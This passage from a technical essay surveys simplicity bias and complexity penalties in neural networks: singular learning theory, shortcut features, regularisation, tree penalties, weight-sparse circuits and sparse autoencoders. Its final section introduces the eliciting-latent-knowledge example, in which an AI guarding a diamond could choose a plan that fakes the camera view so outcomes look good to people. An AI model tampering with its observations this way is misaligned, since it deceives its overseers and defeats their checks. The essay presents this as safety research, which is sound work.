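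Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in billions of dimensions, so they estimated λ with a random walk that starts at the trained weights and is biased toward low loss. The estimate is the average rise in loss during the walk multiplied by B, the strength of that bias. A loss of w² gives an average rise of 1/(2B), and w⁴ gives 1/(4B), so the estimates are ½ and ¼, the correct values of λ.

In practice, a spring-like force also pulls the walk back towards its start. For a bowl-shaped direction with curvature h and a spring of strength γ, the ideal result falls from ½ to

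½ · Bh/(Bh + γ).

With the values used for Pythia, B = 30 and γ = 300, a direction of curvature 10 counts as ¼ and one of curvature 1 as about 0.05. This may be part of why the estimates of λ came out only in the hundreds. If λ were 500, λ log₂ n for a hundred billion tokens would be about 18,000 bits, roughly one page of plain text. Urdshals and colleagues consider estimates in the hundreds unrealistic for models of this size, so they compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model.

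Within each model, later checkpoints had higher estimates and needed more values per weight. Over selected stretches of training, a straight line fit this relation with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The close fit is limited evidence of a link, because any quantity that rises steadily during training would line up in a similar way. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. A harder test would compare equally trained models that differ in λ.

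The formula that links λ to quantization is also only a rough guide. It predicts

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight by requiring that a grid cell have no more volume than the region of good settings. But a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside. In the second row of the table, the formula gives 5 bits per weight. An even grid needs 10, because it spends as many bits on the free weight as on the one that matters. For Pythia, with λ in the hundreds and up to billions of weights, the formula gives practically zero. It also makes the number of bits grow linearly with λ, whereas the straight lines were fits to the number of values, whose logarithm is the number of bits. So the experiments support a connection between λ and compressibility, but not this formula.

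Other kinds of compression followed λ less closely:

- **Thinner matrices.** When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the share of parameters they had to keep mostly rose with λ. In the largest model it levelled off late in training.
- **Random noise.** Noise proportional to each weight generally did more damage when λ was higher, as expected. Noise of one size for all weights gave a less clear pattern, probably because the size of the weights changed during training.
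- **Pruning.** They removed attention heads at random and retrained the models, but the loss was too erratic for a comparison with λ.

### Robust programs and short programs

A solution can have a low λ because it is short or because it tolerates errors. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes the comparison possible by placing computer programs in a continuous space. Each point in this space assigns probabilities to the symbols the computer might read at each place in the program. The computer draws a new symbol every time it uses that place. An ordinary program is a point where one symbol at each place has probability 1.

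A symbol that the computation never uses adds nothing to λ, because misreading it does no harm. If each symbol has only one possible misreading, a symbol in use adds at most ½, so a short program has a low λ. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that error correction also lowers λ, so a long program can have a low λ too.

Suppose the computer misreads a symbol with probability p, and any misreading makes the output wrong. In their setting the loss grows as the square of the probability of a wrong output, so here as p², and the symbol adds ½ to λ. Now suppose the program runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote. The output is then wrong only if at least two of the three runs go wrong, which happens with probability of about 3p². The loss therefore grows as p⁴, and the symbol adds only ¼ to λ.

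A fragile program of 100 such symbols has a λ of 50. If the vote takes 30 more symbols, all unprotected, they contribute 15 to λ and the original 100 now contribute 25, for a total of 40. By this measure the program with the vote is simpler, although it is longer and takes at least three times as long to run.

The two programs compute the same function f, so K(f) is the same for both. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can favor one way of computing a function over another, even when both predict equally well. It remains unknown whether ordinary network training similarly favors error correction. One place to look is the "backup heads" in transformers, attention heads that take over when researchers disable another head.

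### Does a low coefficient explain good generalisation?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low λ need not mean a simple function, so the theory doesn't explain why networks do well on new data. His example is a learner with 15 weights that computes polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Many of these polynomials fit the only training point, (1, 1). Skalse claims the learner would favour complex solutions, because the weights in a long product can vary in many ways without changing the result.

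The example doesn't quite work. A coefficient of zero leaves the weights at least as much freedom as a nonzero one, since if one weight in the product is zero, the others can be anything. With squared error and at least five different inputs, each coefficient adds ½ to λ whether it is zero or not, so λ is 2½ for every polynomial, and the multiplicity slightly favours the lower powers.

However, it is easy to build a learner that does what Skalse describes. One example is y = u² + (1 − u²)x⁴, with a single weight u. The function is the constant 1 at u = 1 and x⁴ at u = 0. Changing u by a small amount e changes the function in proportion to e at u = 1 and to e² at u = 0. The squared errors therefore grow as e² and e⁴, so λ is ½ for the constant and ¼ for x⁴.

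Murfet, replying to Skalse, agreed that such learners exist. He said that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity doesn't refer to any such search. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. But he said it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, because nobody understands what distinguishes networks from other models of this kind or what makes a dataset "natural".

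Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, but the two still disagreed about what to study next. Murfet thought it was progress to reduce the second question to why networks have low coefficients on natural data, while Skalse preferred to study which functions random weights produce. According to the summary of a talk titled *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the theory explains why networks generalise, which is a stronger claim than Murfet's.

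Other replies gave reasons to expect λ and simplicity to agree in real networks. Suppose a network with four hidden units learns from data that a network with three could have produced. If the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value, which lowers λ. Similarly, if a ReLU network computes a straight line across one of its bends, the bend can move along the line without changing the function. In both cases, λ favours functions that need few units, much as the weight penalty did in curve fitting. Skalse accepted that λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but pointed out that this is an additional assumption.

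The theory also describes a Bayesian learner with very large amounts of data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with finite data the theory's approximations can be badly wrong for networks, with errors that may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Murfet considers this an empirical question and says the approximation has worked surprisingly well in small experiments.

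### If training minimised the coefficient

If training did select the solution with the lowest λ, it would favour solutions that depend on few precisely set weights, even if this robustness made them longer and slower to run. In the tree photographs, the green-pixel rule would probably have the lower λ, since it presumably needs fewer precise weights.

Human description length gives yet another ordering. A person would describe the error-correcting program as the original plus "do it three times and go with the majority". That adds nine words to the description, while the program grows by 30 symbols and λ falls by 10.

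Skalse raises a related problem. The theory guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior built into the network, so the guarantee is useful only if that prior resembles what people expect of real problems. The Pythia experiments can't show whether it does, because they measured only how well the models predicted text. A more direct test would train networks on Feldman's rules, estimate λ for each rule, rank the rules by λ, and compare that ranking with the mistakes people made on them.

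## Shortcut features: when the shorter description is the wrong one

In the earlier example of the tree photographs, a network could fit the data by detecting trees or by detecting green pixels. Researchers have built real datasets like this, in which a simpler cue usually accompanies the one the designers intend. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues coined the term *shortcut learning* in 2020 for deep networks' tendency to exploit surface regularities instead of learning the intended structure of the task.

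### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict which cue a network will pick up. Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe, and encoding the correct labels with its help takes c bits per example on average. For N examples the total is

L + cN.

The description of a rule has a fixed length, while the description of its errors gets longer as data is added. A short rule that makes many errors therefore gives the shorter total description when there is little data, but a longer, more accurate rule does so once there is enough.

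For example, let the colour of an object settle the label in nine images out of ten and be useless in the tenth, while the shape always settles it. A useless cue leaves 1 bit to encode, so colour costs 0.10 bits per image more than shape. If the colour rule takes 50 bits and the shape rule 500, the totals for 1,000 images are 150 and 500 bits, and colour wins. For 10,000 images they are 1,050 and 500, and shape wins. The totals are equal at

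N = (500 − 50) / 0.10 = 4,500 images.

A learner that minimises total description length would use colour up to this point and shape beyond it. With a more accurate shortcut, the switch would come at a larger number of images. If colour needed only 0.01 bits more per image than shape, the learner would use colour for up to 45,000 images.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always matched the label, while its colour, red or green, matched in 75% of the images. Knowing only the colour therefore leaves about 0.81 bits per image to encode. They used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, and trained new ones on datasets of many different sizes.

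The experiment tested which cue a network used by shuffling one cue at a time across the test images and measuring how much accuracy fell. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

To predict where the change happens, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each cue. They measured it with a prequential code, as in the first section, using separate networks trained on data in which they had shuffled everything except one cue. A cue that takes a network thousands of images to learn has a longer description in this code than one it learns from a handful.

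Across all settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were close in absolute terms. When colour was a less reliable cue, the networks switched away from it at smaller dataset sizes, as the formula implies. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only rules that use a single type of cue, but the networks switched gradually.

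This is good evidence that compression predicts the choice between cues, but "short" here means "quickly learned by this network". The study can't show why this network learns colour quickly, or whether a different learner would. The prediction is still informative, because Marty and colleagues measured each cue alone before predicting what would happen when the cues competed. They did this only for small networks and simple images, because the measurement requires training a network from scratch at every dataset size.

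### Too much data

In a second experiment, more data made the networks worse at the intended task. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also reversed the colour code in half of the images, which made colour useless by itself. But a watermark in the rightmost column of pixels identified the code. It was one of 100 random patterns, 50 used only with the normal code and 50 only with the reversed one.

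A network that has memorised the patterns can work out which code applies and then read the label off the colour. This is parity on two bits, where one bit has to be looked up in a list of 100 patterns. The rule is long, but it predicts every label on images of this kind, including the flipped ones, while the shape rule leaves about 0.61 bits per image unexplained. The longer rule is useless on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

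As the theory predicts, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they switched to using the watermarks. This switch should require more data when the set of patterns is larger, because the watermark rule is then longer.

So there can be a range of dataset sizes within which a network learns the intended rule. With less data it uses the shortcut, and with more it uses a complicated cue that fails elsewhere. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can work as a form of regularisation. This holds in their experiment but is hard to apply in practice, because accuracy on new images of the same kind keeps rising when a network switches to the watermarks. The usual test therefore doesn't show when the dataset has grown too large.

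A person would call the colour rule simple and the watermark rule absurd. Most people would also find the shape rule simple, since they can already read digits. In the networks' ordering, the shape rule lies between the other two, so the intended rule is neither the shortest nor the most accurate.

### When a simple cue crowds out better ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had shown earlier, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), how strong the preference for simple cues can be. They joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck, and trained several standard image networks to tell the two kinds of pair apart. The networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle with a random one had no effect on their answers, although one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell cars from trucks.

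In that experiment the digit was at least as reliable as the vehicle, so ignoring the vehicle did not reduce accuracy on data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues also built artificial data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many complex cues that were always right. They counted a cue as simpler if the boundary between the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The networks still used only the simple cue and got about 95% of new examples right. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised many of the ambiguous cases instead of learning a more reliable cue.

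Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of examples was enough for the networks to learn the complex cues perfectly once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one. But under the two-part account, a network need not use every cue it could learn. The simple cue settled 90% of the examples and was useless in the rest, so a complex cue would have saved 0.10 bits per example, as calculated above. Until a network has learned a cue, each label takes about 1 bit to encode. If learning the complex cue took 20,000 examples, its description could be as long as 20,000 bits, and at 0.10 bits per example it would take 200,000 examples to offset that length.

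Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, but no setting they tried made the networks use the better cues. In the experiments where all cues were fully reliable, an L2 penalty and dropout also didn't remove the preference for the simplest one. So regularisation doesn't necessarily prevent this preference, at least on data designed to produce it.

### How much bias a task needs

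The best strength of simplicity bias differs even among ordinary image tasks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They made the models' functions simpler or more complex by smoothing the activation functions or rescaling the normalisation layers. They measured simplicity by how strongly a model responds to coarse features of an image compared with fine detail.

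On small pictures of everyday objects, the models did best with a considerably stronger bias than they started with. On photographs from wildlife cameras, which contain more relevant detail, two of the models needed only a slightly stronger bias, and the third did best on average with a weaker one. When Chang and colleagues strengthened the bias of one model, its accuracy on a new set of object pictures rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 27% under one standard attack, which alters pixels slightly to cause errors. No single setting was best for everything. The exact optimum matters less, because some of the other differences were below one percentage point.

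The best choice of activation function can depend as much on the form of the answer as on the images. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found that ordinary ReLUs were close to the best choice when a network had to sort images of digits into ten classes. When it had to output the digit as a number, activations that led it to learn more complex functions gave better results on the same images.

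Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a small change to a shortcut can determine whether a simplicity bias helps. They added one lit pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed which digit it was. They compared SGD, which tends to learn strong patterns before weak ones, with Muon, an optimiser that learns them at a more equal pace. When tested on digits without the pixel, networks trained with SGD did better than those trained with Muon if the pixel had been faint during training, but worse if it had been bright.

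Making the pixel brighter doesn't change the length of a program that looks up its position, but it does reduce the weight norm, because a smaller weight can then have the same effect on the output. A person would probably find the rule hard to learn at any brightness. In the experiments in *Feature blindness*, people learning new categories relied on overall shape or colour, and couldn't learn to use the location of a small patch even after the researchers pointed it out.

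### Raising the price of complexity

If a penalty counts each bit of the rule λ times, the total is λL + cN. The switch from colour to shape then moves from 4,500 images to 4,500λ, so doubling λ doubles the number of images up to which the colour shortcut has the lower total.

The same change helps at the other end of the range. Suppose some labels are wrong, so shape leaves 0.05 bits per image and colour leaves 0.15. Suppose also that a 5,000-bit watermark rule predicts every label. The lowest total in each row is in bold.

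| Images | Price λ | Colour | Shape | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 950 | **800** | 5,000 |
| 6,000 | 2 | **1,000** | 1,300 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 15,050 | 5,500 | **5,000** |
| 100,000 | 2 | 15,100 | **6,000** | 10,000 |

A stronger penalty favours the intended rule only over longer rules. With 6,000 images, doubling the penalty replaces the intended rule with the shortcut, which is shorter, while with 100,000 images it replaces the longer watermark rule with the intended one.

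Most training also prolongs the problem because, unlike the two-part code, it minimises the *average* error plus a penalty of fixed strength. The weight of the penalty relative to the total error therefore grows with the number of examples. In the colour example, a fixed penalty above 0.10/450, or about 0.0002, per bit would give the shortcut the lower loss however many images there were.

Marty and colleagues used the same weight decay throughout, so their experiments don't test the effect of changing its strength. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this effect for linear models with an L2 penalty. In their set-up, the correct answer depends only on an intended feature, but a second feature is correlated with the intended one, as a blue background is with boats.

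A model with two weights shows what happens. Let the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the correct answer equal the intended feature. With unlimited data, minimising the average squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights gives these results:

| λ | Weight on the intended feature | Weight on the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
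| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

An L2 penalty makes the model use the irrelevant feature, which it would otherwise ignore, because splitting the weight between two features lowers the sum of squares, as with (1, 1) and (2, 0) in the first section. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights towards zero, but the irrelevant feature's share keeps growing. Neither feature has a shorter description here, so the harm comes from penalising squared weights. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights would not cause it.

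With limited and noisy data, some penalty usually improves predictions. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when there are enough examples and the intended features are uncorrelated with each other, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the irrelevant feature. Developers who tune the penalty on the same kind of data will therefore accept some of this reliance without noticing. Removing the penalty doesn't reliably fix this. In experiments with coloured digits and with boats and trucks, two-layer networks used the irrelevant feature even when the penalty was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that a very wide network with random hidden weights behaves like a linear model with a penalty, even if nobody has added one.

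A stronger penalty is safe if the intended feature both takes fewer bits to describe and is more accurate than its rivals. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could help, because a network that has already learned about shapes from other data needs fewer additional bits to use them. If pretraining reduced the shape rule from 500 bits to 40, the shape rule would be favoured over the 50-bit colour rule from the first image, and a stronger penalty would only increase its advantage. They did not test this, and pretraining could also reduce the bits needed to use backgrounds and textures.

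## Penalties meant to keep a network readable by people

The penalties discussed so far measure bits, weights or the robustness of a solution. Other researchers have tried to penalise what people find complicated, but to do this they first need to know which kinds of complexity make a rule hard to follow.

### Which rules people can follow

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this with *decision sets*, which are lists of separate if-then rules. One rule might recommend antibiotics or vitamins for anyone who is hoarse and anxious. The patients were imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about medicine. A second version of each experiment used the aliens' food preferences instead.

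Participants did three tasks. They worked out what the rules recommended, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and decided whether changing one symptom would make a difference. The table shows how much longer a correct answer took for each added piece of complexity.

| What the researchers varied | Range | Extra time, medicine | Extra time, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 to 10 | 1.2 s per rule | 1.0 s |
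| Terms in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | 2.4 s per term | 1.6 s |
| New concepts (combinations of terms) | 1 to 5 | 6.0 s per concept | 5.9 s |
| Repetitions of the relevant terms | 2 to 5 | 1.9 s per repetition | 0.9 s |

Going from one new concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added about 9. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects of size were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table differ on which one. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed symptom than to apply the rules, and they got more of those questions wrong.

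None of the four kinds of complexity clearly reduced accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 people. The results therefore apply to people who are fairly comfortable with logic.

Some lists defined a new concept once and then referred to it by name, while others wrote out the combination of terms wherever they used it. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when it was written out, which surprised the researchers. A penalty on total length would often favour defining the concept. If five rules use the same combination of three terms, writing it out each time takes 15 terms, while defining it takes three terms plus five uses of the name. But a reader who meets the name has to look up the definition, which resembles the retrieval effort in Eisenstat's library.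 Lage and colleagues don't know whether the result would hold for familiar concepts, or for concepts used more often in a list.

### A penalty based on decision trees

A *decision tree* is also easy to follow if it is small. It asks one yes/no question at a time, each about a single input, until it reaches an answer. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used such trees to define a training penalty. They train a tree to imitate the network's yes/no answers and count how many questions it asks on average:

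Ω(w) = average number of questions the tree asks per example.

Training then minimises the error plus λ · Ω(w). Gradient descent can't minimise Ω directly, because a small change in a weight either leaves the tree as it is or changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate Ω from the first network's weights. They trained it on weight settings that came up during the first network's training and on some random ones, after building the tree for each. Its estimate is smooth, so gradient descent can lower it.

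The average number of questions measures how long a typical prediction takes, which can be short even if the tree is enormous. Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network answers yes when x is larger than y. A person can apply this rule by comparing the two numbers, but no finite tree can reproduce it exactly, because each question compares one input with a fixed number. Asking whether x is above ½ and then whether y is above ½ settles half of all cases, and two similar questions settle half of the rest. A tree that continued this way forever would need only four questions on average.

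Since the tree imitates only the network's answers, two networks that give the same answers get the same penalty, whatever their weights. Training can lower the true penalty only by changing those answers. In a demonstration, the correct boundary between two classes of points was a parabola. A strong tree penalty turned the network's boundary into a few horizontal and vertical steps, while strong L1 and L2 penalties turned it into a nearly straight line. Neither boundary matched the parabola, but the steps classified the points better than the line did.

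Wu and colleagues also applied the penalty to medical records and speech. Among networks that a small tree could imitate, those trained with the tree penalty predicted better than those trained with L1 or L2. On an artificial task, networks trained with the tree penalty reached a given level of performance with trees averaging about 10 questions, compared with more than 25 for the other two penalties.

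Such a tree only approximates its network, and the trees agreed with their networks on 81–93% of new cases. A doctor found the tree for predicting who needs a ventilator sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was puzzling because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Trees for this outcome also had the lowest agreement with the network, 81%, so the odd rules may come partly from the tree rather than the network.

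A single decision tree sometimes imitates the whole network poorly. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) uses separate decision trees for contexts that people define beforehand. Both methods need inputs that mean something to a person. With photographs, each question in a decision tree would be about a single pixel, and the penalty would probably favour a network that detects green pixels over one that detects trees in the picture.

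A readability penalty also can't choose between two rules that are equally easy to read. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, a 2018 thesis, networks learned to sort small coloured images into two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The networks consistently learned the rule about the corners. When the thesis added a penalty on how strongly the output responded to the corner pixels, they learned the other rule instead. Marking the corners as irrelevant in 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included some of those images. In this toy example, the penalty reliably selected the intended rule, but only because a person already knew which rule was wrong.

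### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to make the network itself readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI on Python code while holding most weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method sets a fixed limit on the number of non-zero weights instead of adding a penalty with a coefficient λ, but both favor networks with few non-zero weights.

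To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for a *circuit*, a small part of the model that can do the task alone. They trained a switch for every node (a unit, or a channel through which layers communicate) to minimise the error on the task plus the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average activity. At the same overall loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models.

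The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. At the opening mark, an early layer computes two numbers. One is positive for any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines whether the closing mark is double or single. Freezing everything outside such circuits barely affected performance on the tasks, while removing the circuits severely damaged it.

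Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, whereas a person would count the open brackets. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

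So sparsity made an unintended rule visible but didn't prevent the model from learning it. The shared mistake also suggests that dense and sparse models can learn similar rules, and largely the same symbols were hard for both to predict. At a fixed size, however, extra sparsity makes a model's predictions worse.

Making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its predictions and its readability, as measured by circuit size. A model can therefore become easier to read while taking more bits to describe. Specifying the positions of a million non-zero weights takes about 11.4 million bits when there are a billion possible positions, and about 14.7 million when there are ten billion. But each unit in the larger model has fewer connections for a person to trace.

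The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports. As a partial workaround for the extra computation, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

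Adding sparsity to a finished model takes less compute than training a sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a model's attention sparse while preserving its original loss. This method comes closer to changing only the model's readability, although two models with the same average loss can still behave differently on particular inputs.

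### When the readable circuit is the wrong one

Searching for a circuit is itself choosing among explanations that fit some data, with a penalty on size, so it can find a shortcut. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but found that those circuits can misrepresent the model.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules fit all of these: use the gender of the first name, or use the opposite of the second name's gender. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits were wrong almost every time on those sentences,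 so a person who understood one of them would still be wrong about how the model works.

Drori also searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a sensible task with pronouns. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than setting them to their average, but suspects that using the average might have been more faithful. The results count against the search method but provide little evidence about sparse training.

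Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when each weight matters rather than looking for circuits. They set one weight to zero, record where the predictions change, and have a language model write a short Python function that describes those places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from". A description passes if it applies to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where it applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undoes at most 25%.

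On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. Drori's sparse and dense models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. In the sparse model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. This is good evidence that sparsity makes weights easier to describe, although most non-zero weights still failed. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Many failures may come from the restricted language, since it is hard to express "this phrase refers to a person" as a function that checks nearby words.

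### Sparse features

Most work on reading language models leaves the weights alone and translates the activity inside the model into *features*, which ideally correspond to concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* learns this translation. It turns the activity a into a long list of feature strengths f, reconstructs a from them as â, and minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. It applies only to the translation, so it can't change the language model's behaviour. But it affects the account of the model that people read, and sometimes makes that account worse.

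Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active for most words starting with S but not for "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had *absorbed* the general one. When they removed its "starts with S" part, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's answers about the first letter.

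Absorption happens because it lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each correspond to a direction of length 1, and the two directions are at right angles. Representing the word "short" with both features takes strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing between the two directions needs a strength of only 1.41. Both options reconstruct perfectly, so the penalty favours the single feature. The "starts with S" feature then responds to words that start with S except "short", and a person has no easy way to know about the exception. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't remove it.

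Sparsity can also *split* concepts needlessly. Let A and B be two concepts that are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that the three features always give fewer active features on average, because "both" counts once instead of twice. They propose choosing autoencoders by description length instead. If each feature has its own code, the figures are:

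| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | A, B | 0.20 | **0.94** |
| 1% (unrelated) | Only A, only B, both | **0.19** | 0.95 |
| 8% (closely related) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% (closely related) | Only A, only B, both | **0.12** | **0.69** |

The extra feature shortens the description only when the combination is common enough, which is roughly when a person might want a word for it.

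The paper also compares whole dictionaries of features. With k active features out of D and 7 bits for each strength, describing an input takes about k(7 + log₂ D) bits. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000, needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the model's 768 raw numbers takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one active feature, the sparsest possible description. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its own formula gives about 2,000. Both figures are above 1,405, so choosing the shortest description rules out this dictionary even though it is the sparsest.

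In an experiment with handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. The features of sparser ones looked like whole digits, and those of denser ones looked like small fragments. People would probably choose the strokes, though nobody tested this.

Minimising description length doesn't prevent absorption by itself. In a small simulation by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature was active 25% of the time and a specific one 5%, always together with the general one. Coding the two features separately takes 1.10 bits per input, while the absorbed version takes 1.01, so absorption gives the shorter description here too. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in a hierarchy, where the specific feature is coded only when the general one is active.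 The version without absorption then takes 0.99 bits, slightly less than the absorbed one. The version a person would prefer is therefore the shorter one only if the code reflects how the concepts are nested.

Interpreting a language model may not require a separate dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own units can be as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

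### The length of a manual

A forum commenter proposed measuring a network's simplicity more directly, by the length of the manual a person needs to account for a given share of its performance, but warned that the idea was half-baked. Suppose a network with 100 billion weights has a loss of 2, and a 300-kilobyte manual accounts for a loss of 2.5. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes 1.6 trillion bits and the manual 2.4 million.

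This is human description length with an explicit standard of accuracy. Wu and colleagues' decision trees and the Python descriptions of single weights are both manuals of this kind. People can state the tree rule and the green-pixel rule about equally briefly. Unlike a penalty on program length, a penalty on manual length would therefore not be biased towards the green-pixel rule, but it wouldn't strongly favour the tree rule either.

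A manual that accounts only for a network's performance needn't describe how the network works. For the network that adds modulo 113, `(a + b) % 113` gives every answer without describing any of the five clocks. Penalising the length of such a manual could change only what the network does, as with the tree penalty. A penalty meant to make the inner workings readable would need a manual that describes them too. Some of that manual may be unavoidably long, because networks can easily store what people struggle to put into words.

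Nobody appears to have trained a network with this penalty, since somebody would have to write a manual for each candidate network. Language models could perhaps write the manuals, and a second network could estimate their length, as Wu and colleagues did for decision trees. The share of performance that a manual reproduces would still be a weak standard. If a network behaves as intended on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and does something harmful on the other one, a manual that omits the harmful case is shorter and still describes 99.9% of the behaviour correctly.

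## Honest answers or predicted human answers: complexity penalties on a reporter

Developers could find out what information a network contains by training it to answer questions, instead of by examining its inner workings. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this training could go wrong and which penalties might help.

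In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the *predictor*, receives the camera's view so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that puts a fake picture in front of the camera also looks good, even if a thief steals the diamond. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, since it predicted the video correctly, but the video doesn't show it.

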